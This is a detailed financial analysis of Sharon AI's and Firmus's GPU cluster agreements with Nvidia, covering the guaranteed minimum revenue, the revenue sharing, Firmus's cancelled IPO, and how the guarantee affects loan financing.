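Murdoch and Chen (2026), in *Australian Nvidia-backed AI data centre operator Firmus scraps $5 billion IPO*, reported lukewarm demand for what would have been Australia's second-largest new share sale. News that the CDC partnership had ended came out on 6 October, while the banks were collecting orders, and a day later they were considering cutting the price to A$9 a share. Firmus withdrew the offer on 9 October, blaming market volatility and saying that the available terms did not reflect the strength of its business.

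Existing investors had planned to buy about half of the shares on offer, according to TMTPost's *据称Firmus在搁置IPO计划后寻求融资至多30亿美元*. Firmus needed only about $2.5 billion from other investors but could not raise it at a price the board would accept. Market volatility may explain part of this, but the price was very high for a company with so little revenue. Montinvest's *$6 billion hype or structural risk?*, a sceptical fund manager's commentary on the planned listing, had questioned the company's efficiency figures and governance when the valuation was far lower.

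The brokers had claimed that demand was well above the size of the offer. AAP's *Corporate watchdog to probe failed $44b Firmus float* (2026) reports that Australia's corporate regulator has since begun early inquiries into whether the brokers misrepresented the listing or had conflicts of interest. These inquiries are not a finding against Firmus.

Firmus still needs the money. It had planned to spend about A$4.4 billion of the float's proceeds on servers and their deployment in Tasmania and Southeast Asia, and some payments for the Batam GPUs were due by December. Some investors were also entitled to bonus shares if Firmus had not listed by 30 November, which would reduce other shareholders' stakes. On the day it withdrew the float, Firmus was already discussing a private raise of $2 billion to $3 billion with existing investors, possibly through a mix of shares and debt.

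### Nvidia's three roles

Later in October, The Information's *Nvidia Moves to Back GPU Cloud Provider Firmus After Investors Balk* reported that Nvidia was in talks to invest hundreds of millions of dollars more in Firmus. Nvidia already sells GPUs to Firmus, owns part of the company and provides credit support for the Batam project. By contrast, Sharon AI has said that Nvidia owns none of its shares.

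This makes Nvidia's investment a poor guide to what Firmus is worth. An ordinary investor makes money only if the shares do well, but Nvidia also profits when Firmus spends the investment on GPUs, so Nvidia could reasonably buy shares at a price that other investors would refuse.

For lenders, Nvidia's shareholding is more reassuring. If Firmus ran short of cash, Nvidia could lose a large customer and the value of its Firmus shares, so it has good reason to help. But owning shares does not oblige Nvidia to put in more money or repay Firmus's debts, so lenders can count only on what Nvidia has promised in writing.

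## Reading the agreement: the guaranteed price and Nvidia's share

On 12 June 2026 Sharon AI summarised its six-year agreement with Nvidia in a Form 8-K, which US-listed companies use to report major events. The company valued the agreement at up to $4.88 billion for up to 40,000 GPUs. In August chief executive James Manning explained how the two companies would divide the revenue. The guaranteed price per hour and Nvidia's percentage are not public. The price can be estimated, but any figure for the percentage is still an assumption.

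### Nvidia signs as a customer

The agreement consists of a Master Cloud Services Agreement, which sets the general terms on which Sharon AI provides computing power, and an order form, which records what Nvidia has ordered. Formally, Nvidia is a cloud customer that has reserved a very large cluster. Unlike an ordinary customer, it lets Sharon AI sell the reserved capacity to other companies.

Nvidia's commitment is a contract to rent computing power, not to repay Sharon AI's debts. Suppose Sharon AI borrows $1 billion, installs the GPUs a year late and misses a loan payment. Nothing Sharon AI has disclosed would oblige Nvidia to pay the lender. An ordinary loan guarantee would protect the lender even if the GPUs never worked, but Nvidia's commitment depends on Sharon AI delivering capacity that Nvidia or someone else can use.

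The contract's form also explains why Sharon AI could count Nvidia's 72 megawatts as contracted to "end customers". In practice, Nvidia will be the end customer only for the GPUs that nobody else rents. Sharon AI calls the whole arrangement AICP, which Sean spells out as AI Compute Program.

### What each company keeps

Manning said on Sharon AI's August earnings call that commentators had misunderstood the deal, and that Nvidia's guaranteed price is "a floor, not a ceiling". Sharon AI expects to rent out much of the capacity for more than that. When it does, it keeps all of the guaranteed price and shares only the excess with Nvidia.

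The companies' written announcements were less precise. Sharon AI in its June release and Nvidia in its July post both said Nvidia receives "a share of the cloud revenue on the supported capacity", and Quartz (2026) also reported a share of cloud revenue. A reader of those words alone could reasonably think Nvidia takes a percentage of every dollar a customer pays.

Sharon AI would earn different amounts under the two versions. Suppose a customer pays $4 an hour, the guaranteed price is $2 and Nvidia's share is 50%. If Nvidia took half of everything, Sharon AI would receive $2, the same as it would get by leaving the GPU to Nvidia, so it would have no reason to look for a customer. If Nvidia takes half of only the amount above the guaranteed price, Sharon AI receives $3.

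Manning's version is probably right. Under it, Sharon AI has a reason to sell at any price above the guaranteed one, and it matches what Kress told analysts later that month. Nishball and colleagues had described Nvidia's agreements the same way in July.

Manning also argued, correctly, that the split gives Nvidia a reason to help find customers who pay well. But Nvidia has a larger incentive to find customers of any kind. Based on the prices estimated below and an assumed 25% share, Nvidia would earn about $0.46 an hour from a GPU rented at the August price. If the GPU went unrented, Nvidia would have to pay about $2.32 an hour for it, although it could use some of that capacity itself.

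### "Up to" $4.88 billion

In the 8-K, Sharon AI valued the agreement at "up to" $4.88 billion, but in August Manning spoke of "$4.9 billion of minimum revenue". In results published the same day, Sharon AI (2026) used "up to" for the number of GPUs but gave the $4.9 billion without qualification.

Both descriptions can be accurate. Nvidia guarantees a price for the capacity that Sharon AI delivers, so the guarantee would be worth $4.88 billion if Sharon AI delivered everything on schedule. If it installed only 30,000 GPUs, the guarantee would be worth about $3.66 billion at the same price. Sharon AI can earn more than $4.88 billion if it finds customers who pay more, and less if it delivers too few GPUs or delivers them late. A lender should therefore not treat the full amount as certain, even though Nvidia can easily afford it.

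### Estimating the guaranteed price

There are 8,760 hours in a year, so 40,000 GPUs running for six years provide about 2.10 billion GPU-hours:

40,000 × 8,760 × 6 = 2,102,400,000

Dividing $4.88 billion by that total gives about $2.32 per GPU-hour. Nishball and colleagues got $2.33, a difference that could come from rounding the contract to $4.9 billion.

The real figure is probably somewhat higher, because Sharon AI will deliver the GPUs in phases and, according to the 8-K, all the phases end on the same date. GPUs in the later phases will therefore earn the guaranteed price for less than six years. In August Manning expected to install the cluster over the first half of 2027. If the GPUs start work at an even rate over six months, they run for an average of 5.75 years, and the implied price rises to $2.42. If the phases take a full year, it rises to $2.53.

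The common end date also makes delays expensive. At $2.32 an hour, a GPU that starts three months late loses about $5,100 of guaranteed revenue. For 10,000 GPUs the loss is about $51 million, unless the contract lets Sharon AI move the end date.

By these estimates, the guaranteed price is far below what customers were paying in mid-2026. The AI platform that signed a B300 contract in August will pay about $4.16 per GPU-hour. Nishball and colleagues put the going rate for a GB300 on a six-year fixed-price contract at about $4.00. Nvidia's estimated guarantee is a little under 60% of either price.

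The same gap appears in revenue per megawatt, which doesn't depend on counting GPUs. Nvidia's commitment is worth about $11.3 million per megawatt a year. Sharon AI's other contracts in August were worth about $3.9 billion for 48 megawatts, or roughly $16.3 million per megawatt a year if all of them last five years. Some of the difference may come from extra storage and other services.

Sharon AI's guarantee for new GB300s is low, at almost the same level as rental prices for the H100, a model Nvidia released in 2022. Nvidia reported in August that the H100 rented for about $2.35 an hour on one-year contracts in March 2026. But the guarantee is an average over six years, and by the end of that period the GB300 will be an old model too.

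In the same post, Nvidia gave cloud prices of about $5.30 to $7.05 an hour for the B200, an earlier Blackwell model. Those prices are less useful for comparison because Nvidia did not say how long the rental contracts were, and it had a reason to choose high figures, since it was trying to persuade investors that GPUs hold their value.

Sharon AI may also have settled for a lower guarantee than later companies will get. Nishball and colleagues based their example on an average guarantee of $2.36 over six years, which they placed towards the lower end of the range. They expected most cloud companies to negotiate a higher one. Sharon AI was in a weak position to bargain because it was among the first to sign and had little experience of running large clusters. However, allowing for the phases would put its guarantee slightly above $2.36.

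### A worked example

Let *p* be the price a customer pays per GPU-hour, *f* the guaranteed price and *s* Nvidia's share of the excess. When *p* is higher than *f*, Sharon AI receives:

*f* + (1 − *s*)(*p* − *f*)

Nvidia receives the rest, which is *s*(*p* − *f*). If nobody rents the GPU, Nvidia pays *f*.

Under the August contract, the customer pays $4.16, which is $1.84 more than the estimated guaranteed price of $2.32. If Nvidia's share of that excess is 25%, Nvidia gets $0.46 and Sharon AI receives $3.70. If Nvidia's share is 50%, Nvidia gets $0.92 and Sharon AI receives $3.24.

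The table repeats the calculation at $3.50, roughly what ESDS agreed to pay Sharon AI, and at $5.30, the bottom of the B200 range. Both percentages are assumptions, chosen only to show how much the result depends on the missing number.

| Price per GPU-hour | Sharon AI receives (*s* = 25%) | Nvidia receives (*s* = 25%) | Sharon AI receives (*s* = 50%) | Nvidia receives (*s* = 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
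| No customer | $2.32 | Pays $2.32 | $2.32 | Pays $2.32 |
| $3.50 | $3.21 | $0.29 | $2.91 | $0.59 |
| $4.16 | $3.70 | $0.46 | $3.24 | $0.92 |
| $5.30 | $4.56 | $0.74 | $3.81 | $1.49 |

At $4.16, a 25% share of the excess is only 11% of the customer's payment, and a 50% share is 22%. Nishball and colleagues give an example with a 40% share and a rental price that starts at $6.75 and then falls. Under those assumptions, Nvidia receives about 18% of the revenue over six years.

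If customers rented all 40,000 GPUs in the cluster at $4.16 around the clock, they would pay about $1.46 billion a year. Sharon AI would keep $1.30 billion if Nvidia's share were 25%, and $1.14 billion if it were 50%. With no customers, Sharon AI would receive about $813 million from Nvidia, close to the $817 million average that Manning gave.

If rents stay near their August level for six years, Nvidia would collect about $1 billion with a 25% share and $1.9 billion with a 50% share. The Nvidia equipment is roughly estimated to cost $1.8 billion, so Nvidia could earn as much from the revenue share as from the original sale, but only if its percentage is high. Rents for a given GPU usually fall as newer models arrive, so the actual amount will probably be much lower.

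The example uses a B300 contract because Sharon AI had not announced a price for any of the covered GB300s. When an analyst asked Manning what customers would pay for them, he pointed to the August contract and said prices were at record levels for both products. The GB300's price could well differ from the B300's, because a GB300 system combines the GPUs with Nvidia's own central processors and connects 72 GPUs in one rack, which suits very large models.

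### What the guarantee costs

The revenue share works like an insurance premium that Sharon AI pays only when business is good. Whether it is worth paying depends on how many GPUs would go unrented without the agreement.

An owner with Nvidia's guarantee earns less than an owner without it when every GPU is rented, because it shares revenue with Nvidia. It earns more when half the GPUs are unrented, because Nvidia pays for that half. This comparison assumes that the two owners have identical clusters, can both charge $4.16, and rent out the same proportion of their GPUs.

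The two owners earn the same when the proportion of GPUs rented is:

*f* ÷ (*f* + *s*(*p* − *f*))

With a 25% share, the guarantee would raise Sharon AI's revenue if more than about 17% of the GPUs would otherwise be empty. With a 50% share, more than 28% would have to be empty. A company confident of filling its cluster would expect to lose revenue by accepting the guarantee, though it might still benefit if the guarantee made its loans much cheaper or if it could not borrow without it.

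The guaranteed price affects Sharon AI's income even when every GPU has a customer, because a higher guaranteed price leaves a smaller excess to share. Adding 10 cents to it would bring in about $35 million a year if the whole cluster were empty. If the whole cluster were rented above the guaranteed price, the same 10 cents would add about $9 million a year if Nvidia's share is 25%, or $18 million if it is 50%. A company negotiating one of these agreements should therefore consider the price and the percentage together, since a low percentage does not help much if the guaranteed price is too low to pay its bills.

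Nishball and colleagues calculated that a typical cloud company renting its whole cluster to Nvidia at the guaranteed price would earn a return of around zero, or slightly less. It could repay its lenders, but its shareholders would make nothing. So the guarantee protects Sharon AI's lenders far better than it protects its shareholders, who need customers to pay well above $2.32.

### Terms that could change the result

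The formula treats each GPU separately. The actual contract might instead compare the whole cluster's revenue with a total minimum, which could cost Sharon AI a great deal.

Suppose half the GPUs rent for $4.16, half are empty and Nvidia's share is 25%. If the contract's terms apply to each GPU separately, Sharon AI receives $3.70 for each rented GPU and $2.32 for each empty one, an average of $3.01. If they apply to the cluster as a whole, Nvidia adds $0.24 per GPU to raise Sharon AI's average from the $2.08 that customers pay to $2.32. Across 40,000 GPUs, the difference between the two readings is about $240 million a year.

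The first method better fits a contract in which Nvidia reserves capacity and releases part of it for sale. But Kress called the commitment a minimum revenue guarantee, which could describe either method. How often the companies settle their accounts also matters, because under annual settlement a strong month could cancel out a weak one.

The guaranteed price may also change over the six years. Nishball and colleagues wrote that Nvidia's agreements typically set different prices for different periods. In their example, the first-year price is $3.68. For the six-year average to be $2.36, the other five years must average about $2.10.

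A falling guaranteed price would not change Sharon AI's total income much if customers always paid more than the guarantee. But it would leave less protection in the later years, when the GPUs are older and harder to rent out. Manning expected customers to sign for three to five years, so Sharon AI will have to find new customers for many of the GPUs before the agreement ends. The guaranteed price for each year would be more useful for assessing the deal than an average, which could look reasonable even if the price in years five and six were very low.

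Sharon AI and Nvidia could also disagree about what counts as revenue. Customers often buy storage and technical support along with their GPUs. If Nvidia shares only in what they pay for the GPUs, Sharon AI could charge less for those and more for storage, and keep more of the money. If Nvidia shares in everything, Sharon AI could be giving Nvidia part of the revenue it needs to pay its storage supplier.

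Finally, Nvidia may not always take its share, because of the unpublished criteria that Kress mentioned in August. These might include a minimum level of revenue or the completion of a phase. If Sharon AI's agreement has such criteria, the company could keep more of the excess than the formula suggests.

### What Sharon AI has to do

Nvidia's guarantee comes with conditions, several of which Sharon AI listed in the 8-K. The first concerns delivery. Sharon AI delivers the cluster in phases, so it can start earning before the whole cluster is ready, but it would earn nothing under the guarantee for any phase it fails to deliver.

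Once the GPUs are running, Sharon AI has to keep them available for an agreed proportion of the time and repair faults within agreed periods. At an assumed threshold of 99%, each GPU could be out of service for about 88 hours a year. A contract could measure availability for each GPU, each rack or the whole cluster. The strictest version would be much harder to meet, since one fault in a shared component can stop all 72 GPUs in a rack.

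An ordinary cloud customer usually gets a discount when service falls below the promised level. Under this agreement, a shortfall could also weaken the guarantee that the loans depend on, which is a serious risk for a company new to clusters of this size.

The agreement also provides for audits. Nvidia needs some way to check Sharon AI's figures, because Sharon AI would gain by reporting a lower price than customers paid. Audits could also settle disputes about how much of a payment was for GPUs and how much for other services.

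The grounds for termination are breach, insolvency and worsened finances. Breach and insolvency are common in commercial contracts, although a lender would want Sharon AI to have time to correct a breach before Nvidia could leave. Worsened finances are more troubling as a ground. This ground presumably protects Nvidia from depending on a supplier that is running out of money, but it could end the guarantee just when lenders needed it most, leaving Sharon AI with the GPUs and the debt.

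How the agreement measures worsened finances therefore matters. If the test used net losses, a rising share price could put the guarantee at risk even while Sharon AI had plenty of cash, because the higher price would increase the reported loss on the convertible notes, as it did in the second quarter of 2026. A test based on cash or missed debt payments would better show whether Sharon AI could keep the cluster running.

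If Sharon AI's agreement includes the customer-approval rule that the *Wall Street Journal* reported, Nvidia could also turn away a customer offering a good price. But Nvidia would then have to pay the guaranteed price if the GPUs stayed unused, which gives it a reason not to refuse too often.

### The contract itself

The full contract would answer most of these questions, but the 8-K only summarizes it. As of 8 August, the contract was not on BamSEC's list of Sharon AI's filed contracts, which consisted mainly of employment contracts and agreements to sell shares and notes. The list did include a 72-page Master Services Agreement, but Sharon AI had attached that to a quarterly report filed before the date of the Nvidia agreement.

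Sharon AI removed information from the published copy of that earlier contract that it considered immaterial and normally kept confidential. It could try to redact the guaranteed price and Nvidia's percentage from this agreement too. A redacted copy could still show whether the guarantee applies to each GPU or to the whole cluster, how the agreement defines worsened finances, and how long Sharon AI has to correct a breach.

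Unlike lenders, shareholders usually can't ask to see the full contract in confidence, so they have to rely on estimates like the ones above until Sharon AI reports revenue from the covered GPUs. Even then, they may not be able to work out Nvidia's percentage if Sharon AI combines that revenue with revenue from other customers.

### What is known about Firmus's terms

Much less is public about Firmus's agreement. In its July post, Nvidia gave the size of the Batam campus but no guaranteed price, percentage or length of commitment. Nishball and colleagues expected Firmus to share part of its revenue above the guaranteed level, but they inferred this from how Nvidia's other agreements work.

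Firmus expects the Batam partnership to bring in $25 billion to $30 billion over six years. If all 170,000 GPUs ran for the whole period, they would provide about 8.94 billion GPU-hours, which implies a price of $2.80 to $3.36 per GPU-hour. If the GPUs came online gradually, the implied price would be higher, as it is for Sharon AI.

| | Sharon AI | Firmus |
|---|---|---|
| Covered capacity | 72 MW in Australia | 360 MW planned in Batam |
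| GPUs | Up to 40,000 GB300s | Up to 170,000, model not specified |
| Six-year revenue | Up to $4.88 billion guaranteed by Nvidia | $25 billion to $30 billion expected by Firmus |
| Implied price per GPU-hour | About $2.32 | About $2.80 to $3.36 |
| Nvidia's share | Part of the revenue above the guaranteed price, percentage undisclosed | Undisclosed |

The two prices measure different things. Sharon AI's is an estimate of the minimum that Nvidia will pay. Firmus's is based on revenue that Nishball and colleagues attributed to customers and *The Business Times* attributed to committed agreements. That revenue may include rent from AI companies, Nvidia's minimum, or both.

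If the whole amount came from Nvidia's minimum, Firmus's guaranteed price would be 20% to 45% higher than Sharon AI's. That is possible, because Firmus has more operating experience and Nvidia owns some of its shares. But if the amount is a forecast of what customers will pay, it suggests that Firmus expects rents well below the $4.16 in Sharon AI's August contract, and it can't be used to estimate the guaranteed price.

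Nishball and colleagues expected each cloud company to negotiate its own guaranteed prices and revenue share, so Firmus's terms can't be inferred from Sharon AI's. A lender considering the Batam project would need to see Firmus's own contract, especially the guaranteed price for each year and the circumstances in which Nvidia could withdraw.

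## Raising the money, with and without Nvidia's guarantee

Before it signed with Nvidia, Sharon AI had enough cash for about a fifth of the 40,000 GPUs in the agreement, and it needed that cash for other customers. It raised $1.6 billion within weeks of signing. The agreement let Sharon AI start on the whole cluster before finding customers to rent it.

Firmus already had a $10 billion loan facility when it announced its Batam campus, so it could probably have built something there without Nvidia's help. The guarantee's main effect may be to let Firmus build for small AI companies whose contracts would not satisfy a lender.

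### What 40,000 GPUs cost

Sharon AI has not published the price of the cluster. The Nvidia equipment alone would cost roughly $1.8 billion, or $45,000 per GPU, and Sharon AI also has to pay for storage, other suppliers' equipment and installation.

Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom*, a law firm's guide for investors, puts the cost of an AI data centre at $21 million to $31 million per megawatt, including GPUs and servers. For 72 megawatts, that is $1.5 billion to $2.2 billion. However, the cost per megawatt includes $8 million to $14 million for the building, which Sharon AI leases. The rest is well below what Nvidia alone says it earns per megawatt, so the guide's range probably reflects older or less densely packed hardware.

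Nishball and colleagues found that a cloud company renting everything to Nvidia at the guaranteed price would repay its lenders but earn its shareholders roughly nothing, which gives another way to estimate the cost of Sharon AI's cluster. If running costs take 25% of the guaranteed revenue and lenders provide 70% of the money at 10% over six years, the cluster would have to cost about $2.9 billion for shareholders to get back exactly what they put in.

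A figure of $2.5 billion, or $62,500 per GPU, is a reasonable working estimate. It could easily be wrong by several hundred million dollars.

### What Sharon AI could afford before June

Sharon AI had revenue of $294,000 in the first quarter of 2026, according to OpenCapital's *SharonAI Holdings, Inc. SHAZ Q1 2026 Annual earnings* (2026). That would have bought about five GPUs. The company had $164 million in cash at the end of March and raised $350 million in April, for a total of about $514 million before fees and spending.

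That was enough for about 8,200 GPUs at $62,500 each, roughly the number Sharon AI had promised to ESDS alone. Customer deposits and loans could pay for more, but Sharon AI was also about to start work for the global technology company that signed in May.

Selling shares at the March price would not have solved the problem either. OpenCapital put Sharon AI's market value at about $367 million. If the company had sold $2.5 billion of new shares at that valuation, the buyers would have owned 87% of it.

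### How Sharon AI raised $2.2 billion

Sharon AI raised about $580 million between December 2025 and April 2026, before the Nvidia agreement, and $1.6 billion afterwards. Most of it came from shares and convertible notes.

| Date | Type of funding | Amount | Price | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Convertible notes | $103.4 million | 12% interest if the company did not list within four months | – |
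| By February 2026 | GPU-backed loan facility from USD.AI | Up to $500 million | Undisclosed | GPUs in Australia and the wider region |
| February 2026 | Shares, in the Nasdaq listing | $125 million | – | – |
| April 2026 | Convertible notes due 2031 | $350 million | 6% interest | GPUs and networking |
| June 2026 | Shares and pre-funded warrants | About $900 million | $68.73 a share | Nvidia cluster and wider expansion |
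| June 2026 | Convertible notes due 2032 | $700 million | 4.75% interest | Nvidia cluster and wider expansion |
| October 2026 | GPU-backed loan | $356 million | 9.95% fixed interest | GPUs due by mid-2027 |

The December notes put Sharon AI under pressure to list quickly. According to the accounts of SharonAI Holdings, their interest rate would have risen to 15% if the company had not listed after a year. It listed within about two months.

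Sharon AI also had smaller sources of money. Digital Alpha, an investment firm with ties to Cisco, had backed it. According to Quartr, another arrangement let the company borrow $7.5 million and sell up to $50 million of new shares when it needed cash. These sums would have helped pay for a cluster of a few hundred GPUs, but they were small compared with the cost of a cluster of 40,000.

The USD.AI facility has so far been much less useful than it looks. USD.AI arranges loans against GPUs and records them on a blockchain. Sharon AI announced the facility as non-recourse, so if the borrower fails to pay, the lender can generally claim only the assets behind the loan.

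However, USD.AI had only approved the $500 million, and Sharon AI still had to draw it in stages. It planned to start with $65 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to BriefGlance's *Sharon AI Secures $500M Debt Facility for GPU-Backed AI Infrastructure Expansion*. Its total debt at the end of that quarter was $6 million, so it can't have drawn the full $65 million by then. As late as September, USD.AI's biggest loan to any borrower was $128.9 million, about a quarter of the amount approved for Sharon AI, according to *USD.AI Announces $128.9M GPU Financing Facility, Its Largest to Date* (2026).

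The April notes were the first financing large enough to pay for a big cluster. Oaktree Capital Management, an American investment firm that also helped lead the Nasdaq listing, led the sale (Sharon AI, 2026). Noteholders can exchange the notes for shares at a price 20% above the market price at the time of the sale (BriefGlance's *Sharon AI Secures $350 Million Convertible Note Offering*). The notes therefore cost existing shareholders less than selling shares in April would have, but they were still expensive once the share price rose. Sharon AI's $400.4 million second-quarter charge on its convertible notes gives a rough idea of how much value passed to noteholders.

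The June financing followed directly from the Nvidia agreement. Sharon AI said it would use the money for the 40,000 GB300s and for its wider expansion. Oaktree and Situational Awareness, an AI-focused hedge fund, led the financing. Some investors bought pre-funded warrants instead of shares. The buyer pays almost the full share price upfront and can take the share later, so the warrants dilute existing shareholders just as new shares do.

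At $68.73 each, $900 million buys about 13 million shares and warrants. OpenCapital's figures imply that Sharon AI had an average of about 14 million shares in the first quarter, so the sale was very large for a company of its size. The new investors probably ended up with less than half of the company. Raising $900 million at the March valuation would have given them about 71%.

The Nvidia agreement probably helped Sharon AI's June funding most by raising its share price. The $950 million technology contract Sharon AI signed in May and increasing GPU rents also contributed to the rise. But it is hard to imagine investors putting in $900 million, more than twice the company's March value, without the agreement.

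### The October loan and the money still needed

In August, chief executive James Manning said debt talks were "very advanced" and lenders had finished their technical checks. On 1 October, Sina Finance's *SHARON AI获得3.56亿美元GPU* (2026) reported the $356 million loan and linked it to a plan to install more than 68,000 GPUs by mid-2027. The report didn't name the lender or identify the GPUs that secure the loan, so the loan may not have involved Nvidia's guarantee.

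The interest rate also doesn't settle how much the lender relied on Nvidia's guarantee. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting*, found that the price of AI hardware loans during the year depended largely on the credit of the borrower or its customer. CoreWeave, a larger neocloud, paid about 7% on a loan backed by a contract with Meta. Fermi, which develops power for AI data centres, paid 12.3% to 16.9% on loans secured on turbines and other equipment. Sharon AI's rate was between the two, at 9.95%. It should have been lower if the loan relied fully on Nvidia's credit, unless the lender was worried about the conditions attached to the guarantee.

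Interest on the April and June notes costs Sharon AI about $54 million a year, and the October loan will add $35 million a year once fully drawn. The total is more than twice the company's annualised third-quarter revenue.

Sharon AI will also need more money. At $62,500 each, 68,000 GPUs would cost about $4.25 billion. In June the company had $1.86 billion in cash and had already prepaid about $300 million for equipment, software and leases. The October loan brings the total to about $2.5 billion, so it would still need around $1.7 billion from customers, lenders or shareholders. The gap could be smaller, because B300s may cost less than GB300s and some suppliers may let Sharon AI pay later.

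### How a guarantee becomes a loan

A lender can count Nvidia's guaranteed minimum as revenue even if Sharon AI has no other customers for the cluster. Manning said that lenders "can bank the guaranteed revenues in their models". The amount they will lend depends on how much of that revenue is left after running costs, how large a safety margin they want, and the loan's interest rate and length:

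loan = (guaranteed revenue − running costs) ÷ cover × annuity factor

Cover is the lender's safety margin. If a lender requires cover of 1.3, the company must have $1.30 available for every $1 of loan payments. The annuity factor converts a series of equal yearly payments into the loan they can repay. At 10% interest, paying $1 a year for six years repays a loan of about $4.36.

Sharon AI's guaranteed revenue is about $813 million a year. If running costs are 25% of that, about $610 million is left. Dividing by 1.3 gives $469 million for yearly loan payments, and multiplying that by 4.36 gives a loan of about $2.0 billion.

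Actual loans suggest somewhat tighter terms. Sharon AI's October loan has an interest rate of 9.95%. Six years is probably too long, because Cape Fear Advisors found terms of 4.5 to 4.75 years on the equipment loans that borrowers guaranteed themselves, and *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) describes a $2.6 billion CoreWeave loan with a term of about five years. At 9.95% over five years, the annuity factor falls to 3.80 and the loan to about $1.78 billion.

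The cost and cover assumptions are uncertain. Running costs of 25% would allow $203 million a year, or about $235 a month per kilowatt of capacity, for space, electricity and staff. If running costs were 35%, the loan would shrink to about $1.54 billion.

A guaranteed price that starts high and then falls would help Sharon AI borrow more, because the company could repay part of the loan early. The loan would be about $1.94 billion with the prices in Nishball and colleagues' example, which start at $3.68 and then average about $2.10. The lender would have to agree to much larger payments in the first year.

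Lenders also limit how much of the equipment's cost they will finance. According to Cape Fear Advisors, CoreWeave's lenders covered 70% of the cost of its GPUs in the $2.6 billion loan. With the same limit, Sharon AI could borrow $1.75 billion for a $2.5 billion cluster, almost exactly what the guaranteed revenue can support on five-year terms. Sharon AI would have to provide the other $750 million.

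This match depends on a rough estimate of the cluster's cost, but it fits Nishball and colleagues' finding that the guarantee is just enough to repay lenders. Nvidia may have set the guaranteed price with a typical loan in mind.

A lender will usually expect Sharon AI to spend its own money first. Nvidia's guarantee applies only to capacity that Sharon AI has delivered, so it can't be used to repay a loan before the GPUs are running. CoreWeave's delayed-draw loan partly solves this problem by letting the company borrow in stages as it needs the money. Sharon AI's June financing gave it the money to start.

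### The same cluster without the guarantee

Without Nvidia's guarantee, a lender would have to decide how much revenue it could rely on from customers who had not yet signed. Suppose it assumed half of the guaranteed amount, or $407 million a year. Running costs would stay close to $203 million because idle GPUs use less electricity, but Sharon AI still has to pay for its data-centre space. That would leave only $203 million for loan payments and the safety margin.

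| Revenue the lender counts on | Yearly revenue | Cover | Interest rate and term | Loan the revenue supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's guarantee, initial assumptions | $813 million | 1.3 | 10%, 6 years | $2.04 billion |
| Nvidia's guarantee, terms closer to actual loans | $813 million | 1.3 | 9.95%, 5 years | $1.78 billion |
| Half that revenue, no guarantee | $407 million | 1.3 | 9.95%, 5 years | $0.59 billion |
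| Half that revenue, no guarantee, more cautious lender | $407 million | 2.0 | 15%, 5 years | $0.34 billion |
| Strong customers for the whole cluster at $4.16 an hour, no guarantee | $1.46 billion | 1.3 | 9.95%, 5 years | $3.66 billion |

Halving the revenue the lender counts on cuts the loan by two-thirds, because running costs hardly change. Sharon AI would then have to put about $1.9 billion of its own money into a $2.5 billion cluster, compared with $750 million with the guarantee. If the lender counted on only a quarter of the guaranteed amount, running costs would use up all of that revenue and there would be no loan.

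In practice, Sharon AI might not get even $340 million, given how few lenders will consider a cluster without long contracts from investment-grade customers.

Nvidia's guarantee would be unnecessary for borrowing if creditworthy companies signed five-year contracts for the whole cluster at $4.16 an hour. Their payments could support a loan larger than the cost of the equipment, so the lender's 70% limit would determine the size of the loan with or without the guarantee.

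Lambda, another neocloud, raised about $1 billion of private debt in August to buy Nvidia chips that Microsoft would lease (Stanciuc (2026), in *Lambda inks $1B private debt for Nvidia chip deal*). Microsoft's promise to pay served the same purpose that Nvidia's guarantee is meant to serve for smaller tenants.

CoreWeave's $2.6 billion loan is a partial exception to the rule that lenders want long contracts. The customer contracts behind it last about three years on average, so the lenders are relying on CoreWeave to find new customers for roughly the last two years of the loan. But CoreWeave itself guaranteed the loan. Before June, Sharon AI had little cash and almost no revenue, so its own guarantee would have been worth much less.

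### What each way of paying costs

Sharon AI has used or could use several other ways to pay for GPUs. Their costs are hard to compare because lenders charge interest, investors take part of the company, and Nvidia takes part of the revenue.

| Way of paying | What it costs | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Selling shares | No interest, but existing shareholders own less of the company | The share price |
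| Convertible notes | 4.75% to 6% interest at Sharon AI, plus new shares if the price rises | Investors' appetite for the shares |
| Loans secured on GPUs | 9.95% at Sharon AI, 7% to 15% at CoreWeave | Lenders want reliable revenue and may fund only about 70% of the cost |
| Leasing | 8.28% for SpaceX | The company that owns the GPUs has to trust the renter |
| Customer prepayments | Usually no interest, but possibly a lower rental price | Customers need the cash upfront |
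| Nvidia's guarantee | An undisclosed share of revenue above the guaranteed price | Nvidia has to agree, and the company still has to find the money |

Selling shares is the safest way for the company to raise money because it never has to repay shareholders, but it can be the most expensive for existing owners, as Sharon AI's March valuation showed.

When Sharon AI leases GPUs, another company buys them and Sharon AI pays to use them. SharonAI Holdings already has leases of three to five years on some of its GPUs and networking equipment. Leasing reduces the money it needs upfront, but the owner of the GPUs, like a lender, has to judge whether Sharon AI will keep paying.

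According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX's lease, worth up to $51.3 billion, required it to first provide 15% of the cost in its own cash. On those terms, Sharon AI would have needed about $375 million for a $2.5 billion cluster. It had that much after the April financing, but its credit was not as strong as SpaceX's.

Prepayments are attractive because customers rarely charge interest. Sean reported that Sharon AI's customer deposits had reached about $0.8 billion by the end of September. That is about 17% of the value of its non-Nvidia contracts, within Manning's target of 10% to 20%.

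Sharon AI can't necessarily spend the deposits on GPUs, though. According to Sean, an independent company typically holds the deposit in escrow until the customer accepts the cluster. In those cases, the deposit may reassure a supplier or lender, but Sharon AI still needs other money to buy the equipment.

Large deposits would also exclude many of the AI companies that Nvidia says it wants to help. A start-up renting 5,000 GPUs for five years at $4.16 an hour each would commit to paying about $911 million, and a 15% deposit would be about $137 million.

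Nvidia's guarantee does not replace any of these sources of money, because Nvidia provides no cash. It makes some of them larger or cheaper.

If customers rent the whole cluster at $4.16, a 25% share of the revenue above the guaranteed price would cost Sharon AI about $161 million a year, and a 50% share would cost $322 million. On a $1.75 billion loan, these payments would be like adding 9 to 18 percentage points to the interest rate in the first year. If customers paid only 50 cents above the guaranteed price, a 25% share would cost about $44 million, or 2.5 percentage points.

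Cheaper borrowing would recover part of this. If the guarantee reduced the interest rate on $1.75 billion from 15%, the top of CoreWeave's range, to 9.95%, Sharon AI would save about $88 million in the first year. If Nvidia took a 25% share, the saving would cover its cut as long as customers paid no more than about $3.33 an hour. With a 50% share, the limit would be $2.82.

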